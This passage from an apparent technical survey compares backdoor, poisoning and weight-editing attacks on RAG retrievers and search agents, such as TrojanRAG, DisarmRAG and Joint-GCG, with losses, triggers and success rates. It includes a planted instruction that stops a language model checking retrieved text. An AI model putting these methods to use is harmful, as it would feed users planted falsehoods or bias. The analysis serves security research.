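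The term "white-box backdoor" is accurate here because the supplier fully controls the weights. Unlike an attacker who only poisons training pairs, a supplier chooses the data, the loss and the settings, and can test the backdoor and try again before publishing the model. The supplier still has no access to the victim's running system or to the language model that writes the answers.

Most of these attacks also require the attacker to plant text in the victim's corpus, which takes access that publishing a model doesn't provide.

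### TrojanRAG

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this attack for RAG. The trigger can be a rare string such as "cf" or "tq", which only the attacker will type, or a common phrase such as "Can you tell me", which ordinary users will type without knowing what it does. The attack assigns one false answer to each kind of factual question: "Jordan" for who, "China" for where and "2024" for when. A question about who sings a song in *The Lion King 2* gets the answer "Jordan" when "cf cf cf" is placed in front of it.

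The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker takes a small share of the training queries and adds a trigger to each.
2. GPT-4 writes five short passages for each of these queries that make the false answer plausible. For a question about where the next Olympic Games will be held, one passage explains that the original host withdrew and China stepped in.
3. The attacker trains the retriever to match triggered queries with these passages and clean queries with their correct documents.
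4. The attacker publishes the retriever and gets the passages into the victim's corpus.

The third step uses a joint loss:

$$L=\sum_{(q,d)\in C}\ell(q,d)\;+\;\sum_{\tau}\sum_{(q,t)\in P_\tau}\ell(q\oplus\tau,\,t)$$

Here ℓ is the usual contrastive loss, C is the set of clean pairs, and P_τ is the set of chosen queries with their planted passages for each trigger τ. The first sum keeps ordinary searches working, and the second pulls each triggered query towards its planted passages. To strengthen the match, a language model condenses each case into one statement, such as "China will hold the next Olympic Games", which serves as another positive example.

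Cheng and colleagues prove that several triggers can share one retriever without interfering with each other, on the assumption that every part of the loss is convex. Training on a convex loss can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Neural network losses are not convex, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

For Natural Questions, the attacker poisoned 1,200 queries, about 2% of the total, and planted 6,000 passages among 5.2 million. The retriever was DPR, and the language model read the top five results. With Vicuna as the language model, the share of triggered queries whose answer contained the attacker's exact words rose from 5% in a clean system to 90% with rare strings as triggers and 89% with common phrases. Accuracy on clean queries hardly changed, at 42.0% in the clean system, 39.3% with the rare-string backdoor and 43.8% with the common-phrase one.

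The clean system lacked both the planted passages and the backdoor, so the 85-point rise reflects their combined effect. Passages written for a particular question often rank well without any backdoor. The baseline also varied strangely between language models. ChatGLM gave the attacker's answer for 57% of queries in the clean system, which is implausibly high without an attack. The attack raised this to 83.5%.

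Cheng and colleagues seem to assume that the victim downloads the retriever and the poisoned database together, as a tool for updating a language model's knowledge. A victim who used only the retriever, with a different corpus, would never see the planted passages.

### An unchanged corpus and an agent that keeps searching

In Xu and colleagues' *Backdoor in the Loop*, the attacker supplies only the checkpoint and plants no text. But the attacker must know what is in the victim's corpus, because the training draws its candidate passages from there.

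The victim's system is a search agent, a language model that sends a query, reads the top three passages and then decides whether to search again or answer. The attacker can't see or control the agent's follow-up queries. Each one keeps the trigger from the user's question, but the text around it changes, and so do the passages competing for the top three places, so a backdoor that works on the first query might fail on the second.

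Xu and colleagues therefore train the backdoor on the inputs from every round of a search. The attacker can get these from recorded searches or by running a similar agent. If x_t is the triggered input in round t and p_t is the passage that the attacker wants returned, the attack loss is:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{t}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_t,\,p_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_t,\,d)/\tau}}$$

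The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate passages in the training batch. The attacker multiplies this loss by a weight that sets the strength of the attack and adds it to the ordinary loss on clean queries. Xu and colleagues used it for three aims, which differ only in how the attacker chooses p_t.

The first aim is to suppress evidence. The attacker scores the candidate passages with the original retriever, picks one of the worst matches and trains the new retriever to rank it first. Because the retriever returns only three passages, useless ones soon displace the useful ones.

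For this attack, Xu and colleagues trained a separate checkpoint for each of three triggers, the words "author" and "how" and the symbol "##". Each training set had 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. The retrievers were Contriever-MS and a version of E5 adapted to search agents. The corpus was Wikipedia, and the agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The table gives the results for "author" on 1,000 questions from each dataset. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

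| Dataset | Retriever | F1, original retriever | F1, backdoored, clean questions | F1, backdoored, triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever-MS | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever-MS | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

Adding any of the three triggers lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On clean questions, the backdoored retrievers stayed within 1.92 points of the originals, and the largest change was an improvement. F1 fell more on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, probably because HotpotQA questions require evidence from several documents.

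Inserting a stray word into a question could confuse any retriever, and these figures don't include the original retrievers' scores on triggered questions. In a second test, Xu and colleagues gave the original and backdoored retrievers the same 90 unedited questions, all of which already contained "author", such as those that ask who wrote a book. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoor, so the trigger word itself can't explain the drop.

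The second test also shows that ordinary users would set off the backdoor by accident, and how often would depend on the trigger. Only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain "author", so about eight in 1,000 test questions would trigger the backdoor. If each lost 15 points, the average would fall by about 0.1 points, too little to notice. A trigger as common as "how" would do more damage but be harder to hide.

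### Repeating one document and prolonging the search

The attacker's second aim is to show the agent the same document in every round. Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral and made it the right answer for 2,750 poisoned examples with the trigger "author". On triggered questions, the article ranked first in more than 99.7% of rounds, and for at least 99.8% of questions it was among the top three results in every round, even though the agent kept rewriting its queries. F1 was 22.5 to 30.1 points lower than on clean questions.

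The backdoored retrievers also returned the article for 1.8–2.7% of clean questions, while the original retrievers never did.

This experiment shows that the backdoor persists, but not that an attacker can choose the answer. The cathedral was unrelated to the questions, so it made the answers worse without steering them toward a particular claim. An attacker who wants to spread a specific falsehood needs a document that states it, and a corpus the attacker hasn't altered may not contain one. The attack is better suited to sabotage, or to promoting a page that already exists.

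The third aim is to make the agent search for longer, which wastes the victim's time and money. To choose which passages the retriever should promote, the attacker trains a separate model on recorded searches. The passages that the agent read just before it stopped are positive examples, and those from earlier rounds are negative examples. The retriever then promotes the passages that this model associates least with stopping.

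Xu and colleagues tried three strengths of this attack. The table shows the change on triggered questions compared with clean ones.

| Strength | Dataset | Search rounds | Tokens | Time to answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | HotpotQA | +16% | +14% | +6% | −12.6 |
| Low | TriviaQA | +25% | +20% | +27% | −9.1 |
| Medium | HotpotQA | +50% | +35% | +47% | −27.1 |
| Medium | TriviaQA | +72% | +56% | +64% | −20.4 |
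| High | HotpotQA | +79% | +81% | +80% | −28.9 |
| High | TriviaQA | +88% | +87% | +126% | −24.0 |

Some of the extra searching probably has little to do with the careful choice of passages, since an agent that keeps getting useless passages will tend to keep looking. The cathedral attack was not designed to prolong searches, but with E5 it raised the average number of rounds from 2.2 to 3.0 on HotpotQA (about 35%) and from 1.6 to 2.5 on TriviaQA (about 58%). Both increases fall between those of the dedicated attack at low and medium strength.

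In one published example, the agent was asked who was known as the "Georgia Peach" and answered "Ty Cobb" after two rounds. When "author" was added to the question, it used all five allowed rounds and found no valid answer. The checkpoint in this example had also gone through a step meant to hide the backdoor from detectors. A stronger agent might have answered correctly without searching. All the experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter agent, so the size of the damage may not carry over to the much larger models that companies now use.

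### Editing a finished retriever

TrojanRAG and *Backdoor in the Loop* both train the retriever on tens of thousands of examples. Two attacks from 2026 instead edit a small part of a public retriever's weights. Neither needs the retriever's original training data, although each needs some examples of its own.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MCARA, present CAREAttack in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*. The attacker chooses a set of target queries and five false passages for each. The target query itself sets off the backdoor, so the attack uses no trigger word.

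A layer of a neural network multiplies an input vector k by a matrix of weights W. The attacker records the input k_i that each target query produces in a late layer. The next step is to work out r_i, the change in the layer's output that would move the query's vector towards the false passages and away from the passages that compete with them. The attacker then looks for a small change to the weights, ΔW, that produces all these output changes at once:

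$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\sum_i\lVert \Delta W\,k_i-r_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

This problem has an exact solution, so the attacker can calculate the edit directly instead of training step by step. With a single target query, the solution is:

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

Under this formula, the edit mainly affects queries that resemble the target inside the network, so it can have little effect on other queries. For a query with a different input k′, the output changes by r multiplied by k·k′ / (‖k‖² + λ). If ‖k‖² is 1 and λ is 0.1, the target query gets 91% of the intended change, while a query whose input has a dot product of 0.1 with k gets only 9%.

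With many targets, two queries can have similar inputs but need opposite changes. CAREAttack puts such queries in different groups, calculates an edit for each group and removes the parts of the edits that cancel each other out. The attacker then repairs the damage to ordinary searches by briefly training the edited retriever to rank results for some ordinary queries the same way the original does.

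The attack changed 1.58% of the weights in the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model, and calculating the edit for 100 target queries took about 36 minutes on one GPU. On Natural Questions, the average number of false passages in the top five rose from 2.65 to 4.93. After further fine-tuning on clean data, as a developer might do with a downloaded model, the average was still 4.80.

Liu and colleagues also ran the control missing from TrojanRAG. They planted the false passages but left the retriever unedited, and measured how often Llama 7B gave the attacker's answer.

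| Dataset | Nothing planted | Passages planted, retriever unedited | Passages planted, retriever edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4% | 62% | 86% |
| MS MARCO | 5% | 29% | 78% |
| HotpotQA | 6% | 76% | 81% |

The planted passages accounted for nearly all of the effect on HotpotQA, where the edit added five points, but the edit mattered more than the planting on MS MARCO. TrojanRAG's rise from 5% to 90% may well divide similarly between the two, although its passages, retriever and language model were different.

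The evidence that editing works is stronger than the evidence for CAREAttack's particular refinements. MEMIT, an older method that makes one edit for all the targets together, did about as well as CAREAttack on the same Qwen3 model, with 4.90 false passages in the top five on Natural Questions and 4.86 on MS MARCO. CAREAttack disturbed ordinary searches much less than MEMIT did on that model, but on BGE-M3 it disturbed them more on both datasets. The measure of disturbance is the change in the average number of relevant passages in the top five, so improvements on some queries can hide losses on others.

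Liu and colleagues tested the attack on the same 100 queries they used to make the edit, so the success rates don't show whether a user who worded the question differently would get the false passages. In principle, the attacker could also promote passages already in the corpus, as Xu and colleagues did, but Liu and colleagues used planted ones in their experiments.

### Making the language model trust what it reads

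DisarmRAG addresses a different obstacle, the instruction many operators give the language model to check retrieved text for errors. Current models often reject planted falsehoods when told to do this. In tests by Dai and colleagues, such instructions lowered the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%.

In the attack by Dai and colleagues, the attacker plants false passages and also an instruction that discourages the language model from checking what it reads. An ordinary retriever wouldn't return this instruction, because it has nothing to do with the user's question. Attackers can force it into the results by adding optimised words, as GASLITE does, but the text then looks like gibberish. Dai and colleagues instead leave the instruction in plain language and edit the retriever to return it for the target query.

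A separate network, the editor, produces the change to the weights. The attacker trains it on 100 examples from public datasets to turn the gradient for a query and an instruction into a small edit. Its loss pulls the two vectors together but penalises any movement of the query's vector, because that would change the other results a user sees. The instruction's vector can move freely because nobody searches for the instruction. Once trained, the editor takes about two and a half seconds to produce each edit.

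Dai and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's claim and left out the correct one. In tests with Contriever, Natural Questions and GPT-4o mini, DisarmRAG succeeded for 94% of queries. The most successful attack that only planted text, a version of PoisonedRAG that optimises false passages with the retriever's gradients, succeeded for 48%.

They also retested TrojanRAG under these conditions, and it succeeded for 41–42% of queries when the backdoor retrieved false passages and 62–65% when it retrieved the instruction. The original 90% came from an older language model and a looser measure of success, so TrojanRAG's apparent strength may have depended largely on a model whose answers followed the retrieved text even when it was false.

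Dai and colleagues got the 94% by editing the retriever afresh for each of the 100 test queries, but a supplier publishes one model for everyone. When they put edits for 25 queries into a single retriever, success on Natural Questions fell to 78%. The damage to ordinary searches also grew. On HotpotQA, the ranking measure nDCG@100 fell by 0.26 points with one target query and by 4.64 with 25. Editing does more damage to some retrievers than to Contriever. A single edit to GTE lowered its score on Natural Questions by 2.56 points.

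An attacker who uses DisarmRAG needs a victim who downloads the model, a way to plant text in that victim's corpus, and advance knowledge of a few questions users will ask. Dai and colleagues suggest that the attacker could change the target questions over time by uploading new versions of the model, but this works only if victims keep updating.

*Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasRAG, an attack that also combines a compromised model with planted text, but uses them to spread prejudice. The attacker alters the query encoder during pre-training so that it associates a social group with a stereotype. After the victim has deployed the system, the attacker adds documents to the corpus to reinforce the association.

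### A supplier who can't read the corpus

VenomRACG, the attack on code search from the previous section, has a "white-box" and a "black-box" version. They differ only in whether the attacker can read the victim's code collection. In both, Li, Lin and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls the retriever, a fine-tuned copy of CodeBERT, a public model for code.

When the attacker cannot see the victim's collection, they cluster about 15,750 pieces of code from four public datasets to choose which flawed functions to plant. The public code was longer and more complex than the victim's, but the attack worked about as well with it.

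Li, Lin and colleagues describe this result as strong transferability. It shows that the attacker's choice of documents carries over from one collection to another, with public datasets standing in for the victim's documents. The attack uses no surrogate retriever, because the victim is running the attacker's own model, so the result provides no evidence about whether an attack carries over from one retriever to another.

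An attacker who controls the retriever also still has to plant enough code. The table gives the share of queries containing "file" for which a flawed function reached the top five.

| Flawed functions planted | Attacker can read the collection | Attacker can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| 100 | 82.7% | 80.0% |

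The first row is the same in both columns because clustering doesn't help to choose a single function, so Li, Lin and colleagues planted the shortest one.

On ordinary queries, the backdoored retrievers scored 0.657–0.669 on the ranking measure MRR, compared with 0.614 for the clean one. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor might help the retriever separate concepts. It seems more likely that the clean baseline was weak, because retrievers backdoored with older attacks also outscored it in most cases. A developer who chose among these models by their scores on ordinary queries would have picked a poisoned one.

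## Whether an attack built on one retriever works on another

An attacker who can't supply the retriever, get its weights or collect its rankings can still optimise a document on a public retriever and hope that the hidden one also ranks it highly. Researchers call this transfer, and their results differ sharply. Attacks that produce strings of tokens have success rates below 1%, while the reported rates for several attacks that produce mostly readable text are between 57% and nearly 100%. Much of the gap probably arises because the readable text would have ranked well even without optimisation.

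### Token strings hardly transfer

Zhong and colleagues tested transfer when they introduced their HotFlip attack in 2023. Passages written for one retriever succeeded on a similar retriever for fewer than 0.5% of queries, and never on one from a different family. One of the similar pairs was Contriever and Contriever-MS, so training the same model further was enough to break the attack. Fifty passages written for Contriever also had no effect on the keyword formula BM25.

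When Li and colleagues reran HotFlip in 2025, they tested transfer between seven retrievers: Contriever, Contriever-MS, two versions of DPR, ANCE, TAS-B and Dragon+. For each retriever, they used the Natural Questions training queries to generate 10 or 50 passages, with both the original code and their own faster version. They then added the passages to the Natural Questions corpus and counted how often each of the other retrievers returned one in the top 20 for a test query. Most of the rates were 0.0%, and the attack had minimal effects in a few cases. It also transferred poorly on MS MARCO. Li and colleagues suspect that HotFlip relies too heavily on the gradients of the retriever it attacks, and that retrievers represent individual tokens too differently, but they did not test either explanation.

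Li and colleagues repeated their test in 2026 on eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They tried all 56 pairings on three datasets, with 50 passages each time, and every transfer rate was below 1%.

Some of these results are weak evidence about transfer because HotFlip had barely worked on the source retriever. On MS MARCO, it succeeded for fewer than 1% of queries on four of the eight retrievers, even when it used their own weights. The HotpotQA results are more informative. The passages succeeded for 99.5% of queries on Contriever-MS, 55.0% on BGE-M3 and 43.8% on Linq when each was attacked directly, but they failed almost completely on every other model.

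Contriever-MS resisted passages written for the other retrievers, although it was by far the easiest to attack directly. This makes sense if its main weakness is that it gives long vectors high scores. The other seven retrievers compare only the vectors' directions, so optimizing a passage against them does not favor long vectors.

### Hiding a document without knowing the retriever

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, report an attack that does transfer between retrievers, but its purpose is to hide a document. The attacker can read and slightly edit one document, as a Wikipedia contributor can. They don't know the retriever, the rest of the corpus or what users will ask.

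The attacker adds ten tokens to the end of the document and chooses them as follows:

1. A language model writes several queries that the document might answer.
2. The attacker changes the added tokens to make the document less similar to whichever query is currently closest.
3. The attacker changes the queries to make them more similar to the document again.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps, so that the added tokens have to work against increasingly difficult queries.

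The surrogate is Qwen1.5-4B, a general language model. The attack uses only its word embeddings, which are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before it processes them together. If the document's tokens have vectors x_i and the query's have y_j, the similarity is the average over all pairs:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{sim}}(d,q)=\frac{1}{L_d L_q}\sum_{i=1}^{L_d}\sum_{j=1}^{L_q}\cos(x_i,y_j)$$

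L_d and L_q are the numbers of tokens in the document and the query. This measure ignores word order and context, so the attack can't exploit the way the surrogate's later layers combine words.

The table shows the effect on Recall@50, the share of relevant documents that reach the top 50, averaged over four collections of difficult questions.

| Retriever | Before the attack | After the attack | Change in points |
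|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% | −6.7 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | −4.2 |
| Jina-embeddings-v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | −2.6 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | −2.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% | −2.0 |
| Granite-Embedding-R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | −0.4 |

The largest drop was on Qwen1.5, the retriever from the surrogate's own family. Using word embeddings instead of the surrogate's final vectors also helped the attack most on this retriever, lowering its Recall@25 on the economics questions from 28.9% to 22.3%. For the Jina and Gemma retrievers, the improvement was less than one point.

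None of the attacks that Li, Cao and colleagues used for comparison simply added ten random tokens. Irrelevant text might lower a document's rank by itself, so the optimisation may not have caused the whole drop.

Another comparison suggests that unoptimised text can easily transfer between retrievers. The researchers gave a language model the real query and asked it to write an addition that would hide the document. The additions instead made documents easier to find on all seven retrievers, raising Recall@50 on Qwen1.5, for example, from 44.2% to 49.4%. The researchers suggest that the language model wrote relevant text even when told not to.

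Good retrievers place texts on the same subject close together. According to the theory behind the attack, if the added tokens move a document away from its subject on the surrogate, any other good retriever will therefore probably treat it as off-topic too. But an economics article with ten stray tokens at the end is still about economics, and a better retriever might recognise that. The theory therefore assumes much of the agreement between models that it is meant to explain.

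Hiding a document is also easier than promoting one, because a document can leave the top 50 by moving away from the query in almost any direction, but to enter the top results it must move towards the query and pass its competitors.

Li, Cao and colleagues tried promotion only in a small test. They picked a random economics document, treated it as the right answer to every query and reversed the attack. Recall@50 rose from 0.23% to 0.60%. These figures are puzzling because the collection has only 103 queries, so with one right answer per query, recall should change in steps of about 1%.

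### Readable text that does reach other retrievers

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) makes the strongest claim that promotion transfers from one retriever to another. The attack targets one known query and needs some access to the corpus, because it starts from the passage that already ranks first.

The attacker trims or extends a copy of this passage to about 100 tokens and edits it using Contriever's gradients. The aim is to maximise:

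$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)-\lambda\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{PPL}(d)-50\right)$$

PPL is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Ordinary Wikipedia passages averaged 28.4 in this study, so the penalty applies only to unusually awkward text. With λ at 0.1, a passage with a perplexity of 60 loses one point. Each step changes three words together because replacing a noun, for instance, may require a different verb.

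A language model then adds a sentence, in the style of the passage, that states the attacker's false answer. The added sentence can lower the passage's rank, and the earlier edits are mainly meant to prevent that.

Qian wrote a passage for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries and added them to a corpus of 361,000 passages. The table shows how often each passage reached the top 10 for its query, and how often Llama 2 then endorsed a false answer, as judged by GPT-4.

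| Retriever | Passage in the top 10 | False answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (attacked directly) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The average over the five other retrievers is 64.7%. But each passage began as Contriever's best match for its query in the whole corpus, so another good retriever would probably rank many of them highly too.

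To measure the effect of the edits on Contriever, Qian tested the original passage with the false sentence added but without the edits. That passage reached the top 10 for only 38.2% of queries, so the edits appear to raise the rate by 46 percentage points. There is no such figure for the other five retrievers, where it would show whether the optimisation transfers.

The 38.2% figure is also surprisingly low, since it means that one added sentence usually pushed the top-ranked passage out of the top 10. Yet the edited passages reached the top 10 for 84.6% of queries both with and without an added sentence. The edits may well protect a passage's rank, but it is hard to believe that the two rates would be identical.

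Starting from random passages in the corpus would make a better test of transfer. When Qian did this on Contriever, success fell by only 22 points, which suggests that optimisation can produce much of the attack's success there. If the resulting passages also reached the top 10 on DPR or Cohere's model, their original relevance could not explain it. The published transfer results don't include such passages.

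### Joint-GCG and the missing baseline

*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supplies the baseline that SilentRetrieval lacks. Its attack also targets one known query and assumes full access to both the retriever and the language model that writes the answer. The attacker adds 32 optimised tokens to a passage that states a false answer, choosing them to raise the passage's rank and make the language model repeat the answer.

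The two models split text into different tokens, so the attacker can't simply add their gradients together. Joint-GCG first translates the retriever's gradient into the language model's vocabulary. It then spreads each token's gradient over its characters and averages these values over the language model's tokens. The attacker minimises the combined loss:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ret}},\qquad \alpha=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-P}}$$

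L_gen measures how unlikely the false answer is and counts only when the passage is retrieved. L_ret falls as the passage becomes more similar to the query. P is the passage's lead over the best genuine document, divided by the average gap between neighbouring results. The attack concentrates on the answer when the passage leads by two gaps (α = 0.12) and on retrieval when it trails by two gaps (α = 0.88).

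The Joint-GCG paper tests transfer between Contriever and BGE on MS MARCO and compares Joint-GCG with two other attacks: LIAR, which optimises for the retriever and the language model in turn, and GCG, which optimises only for the language model. The table gives the share of queries for which each attack's passage was retrieved.

| Attack | Built with BGE, tested on Contriever | Built with Contriever, tested on BGE |
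|---|---|---|
| Joint-GCG | 96% | 87% |
| LIAR | 94% | 86% |
| GCG | 97% | 84% |
| Passage without optimised tokens | 98% | 70% |

On Contriever, every attack did slightly worse than the unoptimised passage. On BGE, Joint-GCG did 17 points better than that passage, but GCG, which doesn't optimise for any retriever, did 14 points better. So at most about three of Joint-GCG's 17 points seem to come from optimising against Contriever.

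Even the 17-point gain is uncertain. GCG's passages succeeded against BGE for 84% of queries when the attacker built them with Contriever in the system, but for only 73% when BGE was in the system. GCG doesn't use the retriever's gradients in either case, so the success rate on BGE can apparently vary by 11 points for reasons unrelated to transfer. Wang and colleagues' passages are highly transferable, as they claim, but it is unclear whether their optimisation is.

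### Training on several retrievers at once

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that optimisation itself can transfer between retrievers. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write short false passages for known questions. The reward is higher when three retrievers (bge-small, MiniLM and Contriever) score a passage as similar to the question. It is also higher when the passage shares words with the question, reads naturally and makes a language model give the false answer.

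The passages in Hu and colleagues' attack were retrieved almost every time, even by three systems that the attacker had not trained on: the dense retriever e5-base-v2, BM25 and a hybrid search engine. When they repeated the attack with one surrogate instead of three, the single surrogate helped mainly against a system that used the same retriever, while the set of three also improved the attack on the unfamiliar systems. Relevance alone does not easily explain this difference, because all versions of the attack produced readable text for the same questions. However, the difference was in the systems' final answers, so it is only indirect evidence about retrieval.

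The high retrieval rates are less impressive. In one example, the question is "Which house is now in possession of the Quaffle?" and the attacker's target answer is "Slytherin". The passage states twice that Slytherin has the Quaffle and once that the answer is Slytherin. Almost any search system would rate such a passage as relevant. The reward for shared words also explains why the attack succeeds on BM25, which has no vectors for a dense surrogate to imitate.

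### Why the results differ

The table compares the promotion results. The last column gives the success an attacker could expect on the target without optimising the text.

| Attack | Text added | Target queries | Success on other retrievers | Without optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | nonsense tokens | many, unseen | under 1% | about 0.04%, by chance |
| SilentRetrieval | readable passage | one, known | 57–73% | not reported |
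| Joint-GCG, on Contriever | readable passage and 32 tokens | one, known | 96% | 98% |
| Joint-GCG, on BGE | readable passage and 32 tokens | one, known | 87% | 70% |
| Confundo | readable passage | one, known | nearly 100% | not reported |

Differences in architecture can't explain the conflict. Li and colleagues and Qian both built attacks on Contriever and tested them on DPR, but HotFlip's passages had almost no effect, while SilentRetrieval's reached the top 10 for 72.8% of queries. Similarity between retrievers may still matter for a given kind of text. Qian attributes SilentRetrieval's success on DPR to DPR's similarity to Contriever, and the hiding attack worked best on retrievers in the surrogate's family. But HotFlip failed to transfer even between two versions of Contriever.

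The kind of text probably matters more. As a simplification, suppose that a document's score on retriever A has two parts: m, the relevance that all good retrievers recognise, and u_A, an error peculiar to A. Retriever B recognises the same relevance but makes different errors:

$$s_A(d)=m(d)+u_A(d),\qquad s_B(d)=m(d)+u_B(d)$$

An attack on A can raise either m, the part of the score A shares with B, or u_A, A's own error. An attacker who can use any string of tokens can search vast numbers of texts for one that A scores far too high. Suppose a document needs a score of 0.65 to be retrieved and B does not share A's errors. A nonsense passage with m at 0.2 and u_A at 0.7 scores 0.9 on A but only 0.2 on B. A readable passage with m at 0.7 and u_A at 0.1 scores 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B. Both retrievers would have returned it without optimisation, because m alone exceeds 0.65.

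On this account, the two sets of results are consistent. HotFlip's passages fail on other retrievers because they have little real relevance, while readable passages succeed mainly because they are relevant. The *Confundo* comparison suggests that optimising for several retrievers also helps, since a text that three retrievers all score highly is less likely to depend on one retriever's error.

The number of target queries makes the contrast larger. HotFlip has to cover thousands of unseen queries with 50 passages, so it can't answer each one. Each passage in the other promotion attacks is written for one known question. Covering more questions is harder even with full access to the retriever. When Qian optimised one passage for five related queries, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 84.6% to 58.4%.

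No transfer test has yet separated these two differences. HotFlip might transfer better with one known query, and a readable passage might transfer much worse with many unseen ones.

### A surrogate trained on the target's rankings

MCARA and ReGENT, the imitation attacks described earlier, train their surrogates to copy the target, which none of the main attacks above does. In the simplified model above, training on B's rankings makes u_A resemble u_B. An attack can then exploit errors the target makes, without depending on two independently trained models to share them.

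The earlier results fit this explanation. MCARA lost only about one percentage point by using a trained surrogate instead of the target's own weights. ReGENT's success on factual questions rose from 30% to 65% when extra training doubled the surrogate's agreement with the target's top three results. Both attacks edit readable documents, so they also benefit from ordinary relevance.

Training a surrogate doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. Li, Cao and colleagues compared their hiding attack with PRADA, for which they fine-tuned a surrogate using access to the target and 10% of the data. PRADA lowered Recall@50 on Qwen1.5 by only 1.7 points, while their own attack lowered it by 6.7.

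Li and colleagues deliberately excluded surrogates trained to copy the target from their 2026 test. A target may only appear robust if an attack through a poor copy fails, and good copies of several large retrievers would be expensive to train. The near-zero rates in that test therefore apply to an attacker who uses an existing public retriever unchanged. They are little evidence about an attacker who can collect enough of the target's rankings to train a copy.

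### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Researchers could resolve most of the disagreement by testing the same passages, queries and baselines on the same set of current retrievers. They would need to test both nonsense strings and readable passages, each on one known query and on unseen queries about a subject.

Every test should include the attacker's message without the optimised words as a baseline. A second baseline should add the query's own words to the message by hand, since this takes little effort and often works. *TROPT* makes the first comparison for its direct attacks, inserting the same ten passages with and without their optimised text. A transfer test could do the same with text optimised on a model other than the one under attack.

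The result should be the gain from optimisation, not the raw success rate. If S_AB is the success on target B of text optimised on A, S_BB is the success of text optimised directly on B, and S_0B is the success of the unoptimised text on B, the share of the possible gain that transfers is:

$$T=\frac{S_{AB}-S_{0B}}{S_{BB}-S_{0B}}$$

When Joint-GCG's attack is built on Contriever and tested on BGE, this fraction is (87 − 70)/(99 − 70), or 59%. For GCG's text, which targets no retriever, it is 48%. From BGE to Contriever, the unoptimised passage already succeeds 98% of the time, so Contriever is almost useless as a target for this test. The fraction can't be calculated for SilentRetrieval because the baseline on the other retrievers is missing.

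The targets should include several families of open retrievers and current commercial models. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 is already old. Attacks on each target should use both an ordinary public surrogate and one trained on that target's rankings. If T stays near zero for public surrogates, attackers without access to the target gain little from optimisation and might as well write relevant text by hand. If T is high for readable text on unseen queries, hiding the weights offers much less protection than the HotFlip results suggest.

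## Which attacker is realistic: access, data and cost compared

Transfer doesn't matter to attackers who supplied the target's retriever, or who can download it and attack it directly. The importance of the transfer results therefore depends on which attackers exist in practice. Most papers on these attacks call their own attacker realistic and criticise other papers' assumptions, often fairly, because an attack that does without one kind of access tends to need another.

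The table shows what a typical attack of each family requires.

| Attack | Weights | Target's outputs | Corpus reading | Corpus writing | Training data | Knowledge of queries | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-weight poisoning (GASLITE) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | A sample on the topic | Index the attacker's text |
| Imitation surrogate (MCARA, ReGENT) | No | Yes, for thousands of queries | Returned documents; the whole corpus for MCARA | Yes | No | The exact query | Answer the attacker's queries and index the edited text |
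| Query-free surrogate (*Someone Hid It!*) | No | No | One document | Edits to that document | No | No | Index the edited document |
| Poisoned pairs (grammar errors, one topic) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | A kind of mistake, or a topic | Train on the pairs and index the planted text |
| Supplied checkpoint (*Backdoor in the Loop*) | Full control | No | Yes, or a copy | No | The attacker's own | A trigger word | Download the model and encode the corpus with it |

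Other supplied-checkpoint attacks need more. TrojanRAG and DisarmRAG both require planted text, and DisarmRAG also requires the target queries in advance.

Computing requirements rule out few of these attackers, since optimising a passage or editing a retriever can take less than an hour. Sending the 6,837 queries used to build ReGENT's surrogate would take less than five days at one a minute. Access is much harder to get, and it is the subject of most of the disagreement about which attackers are realistic.

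### Whether the weights are secret

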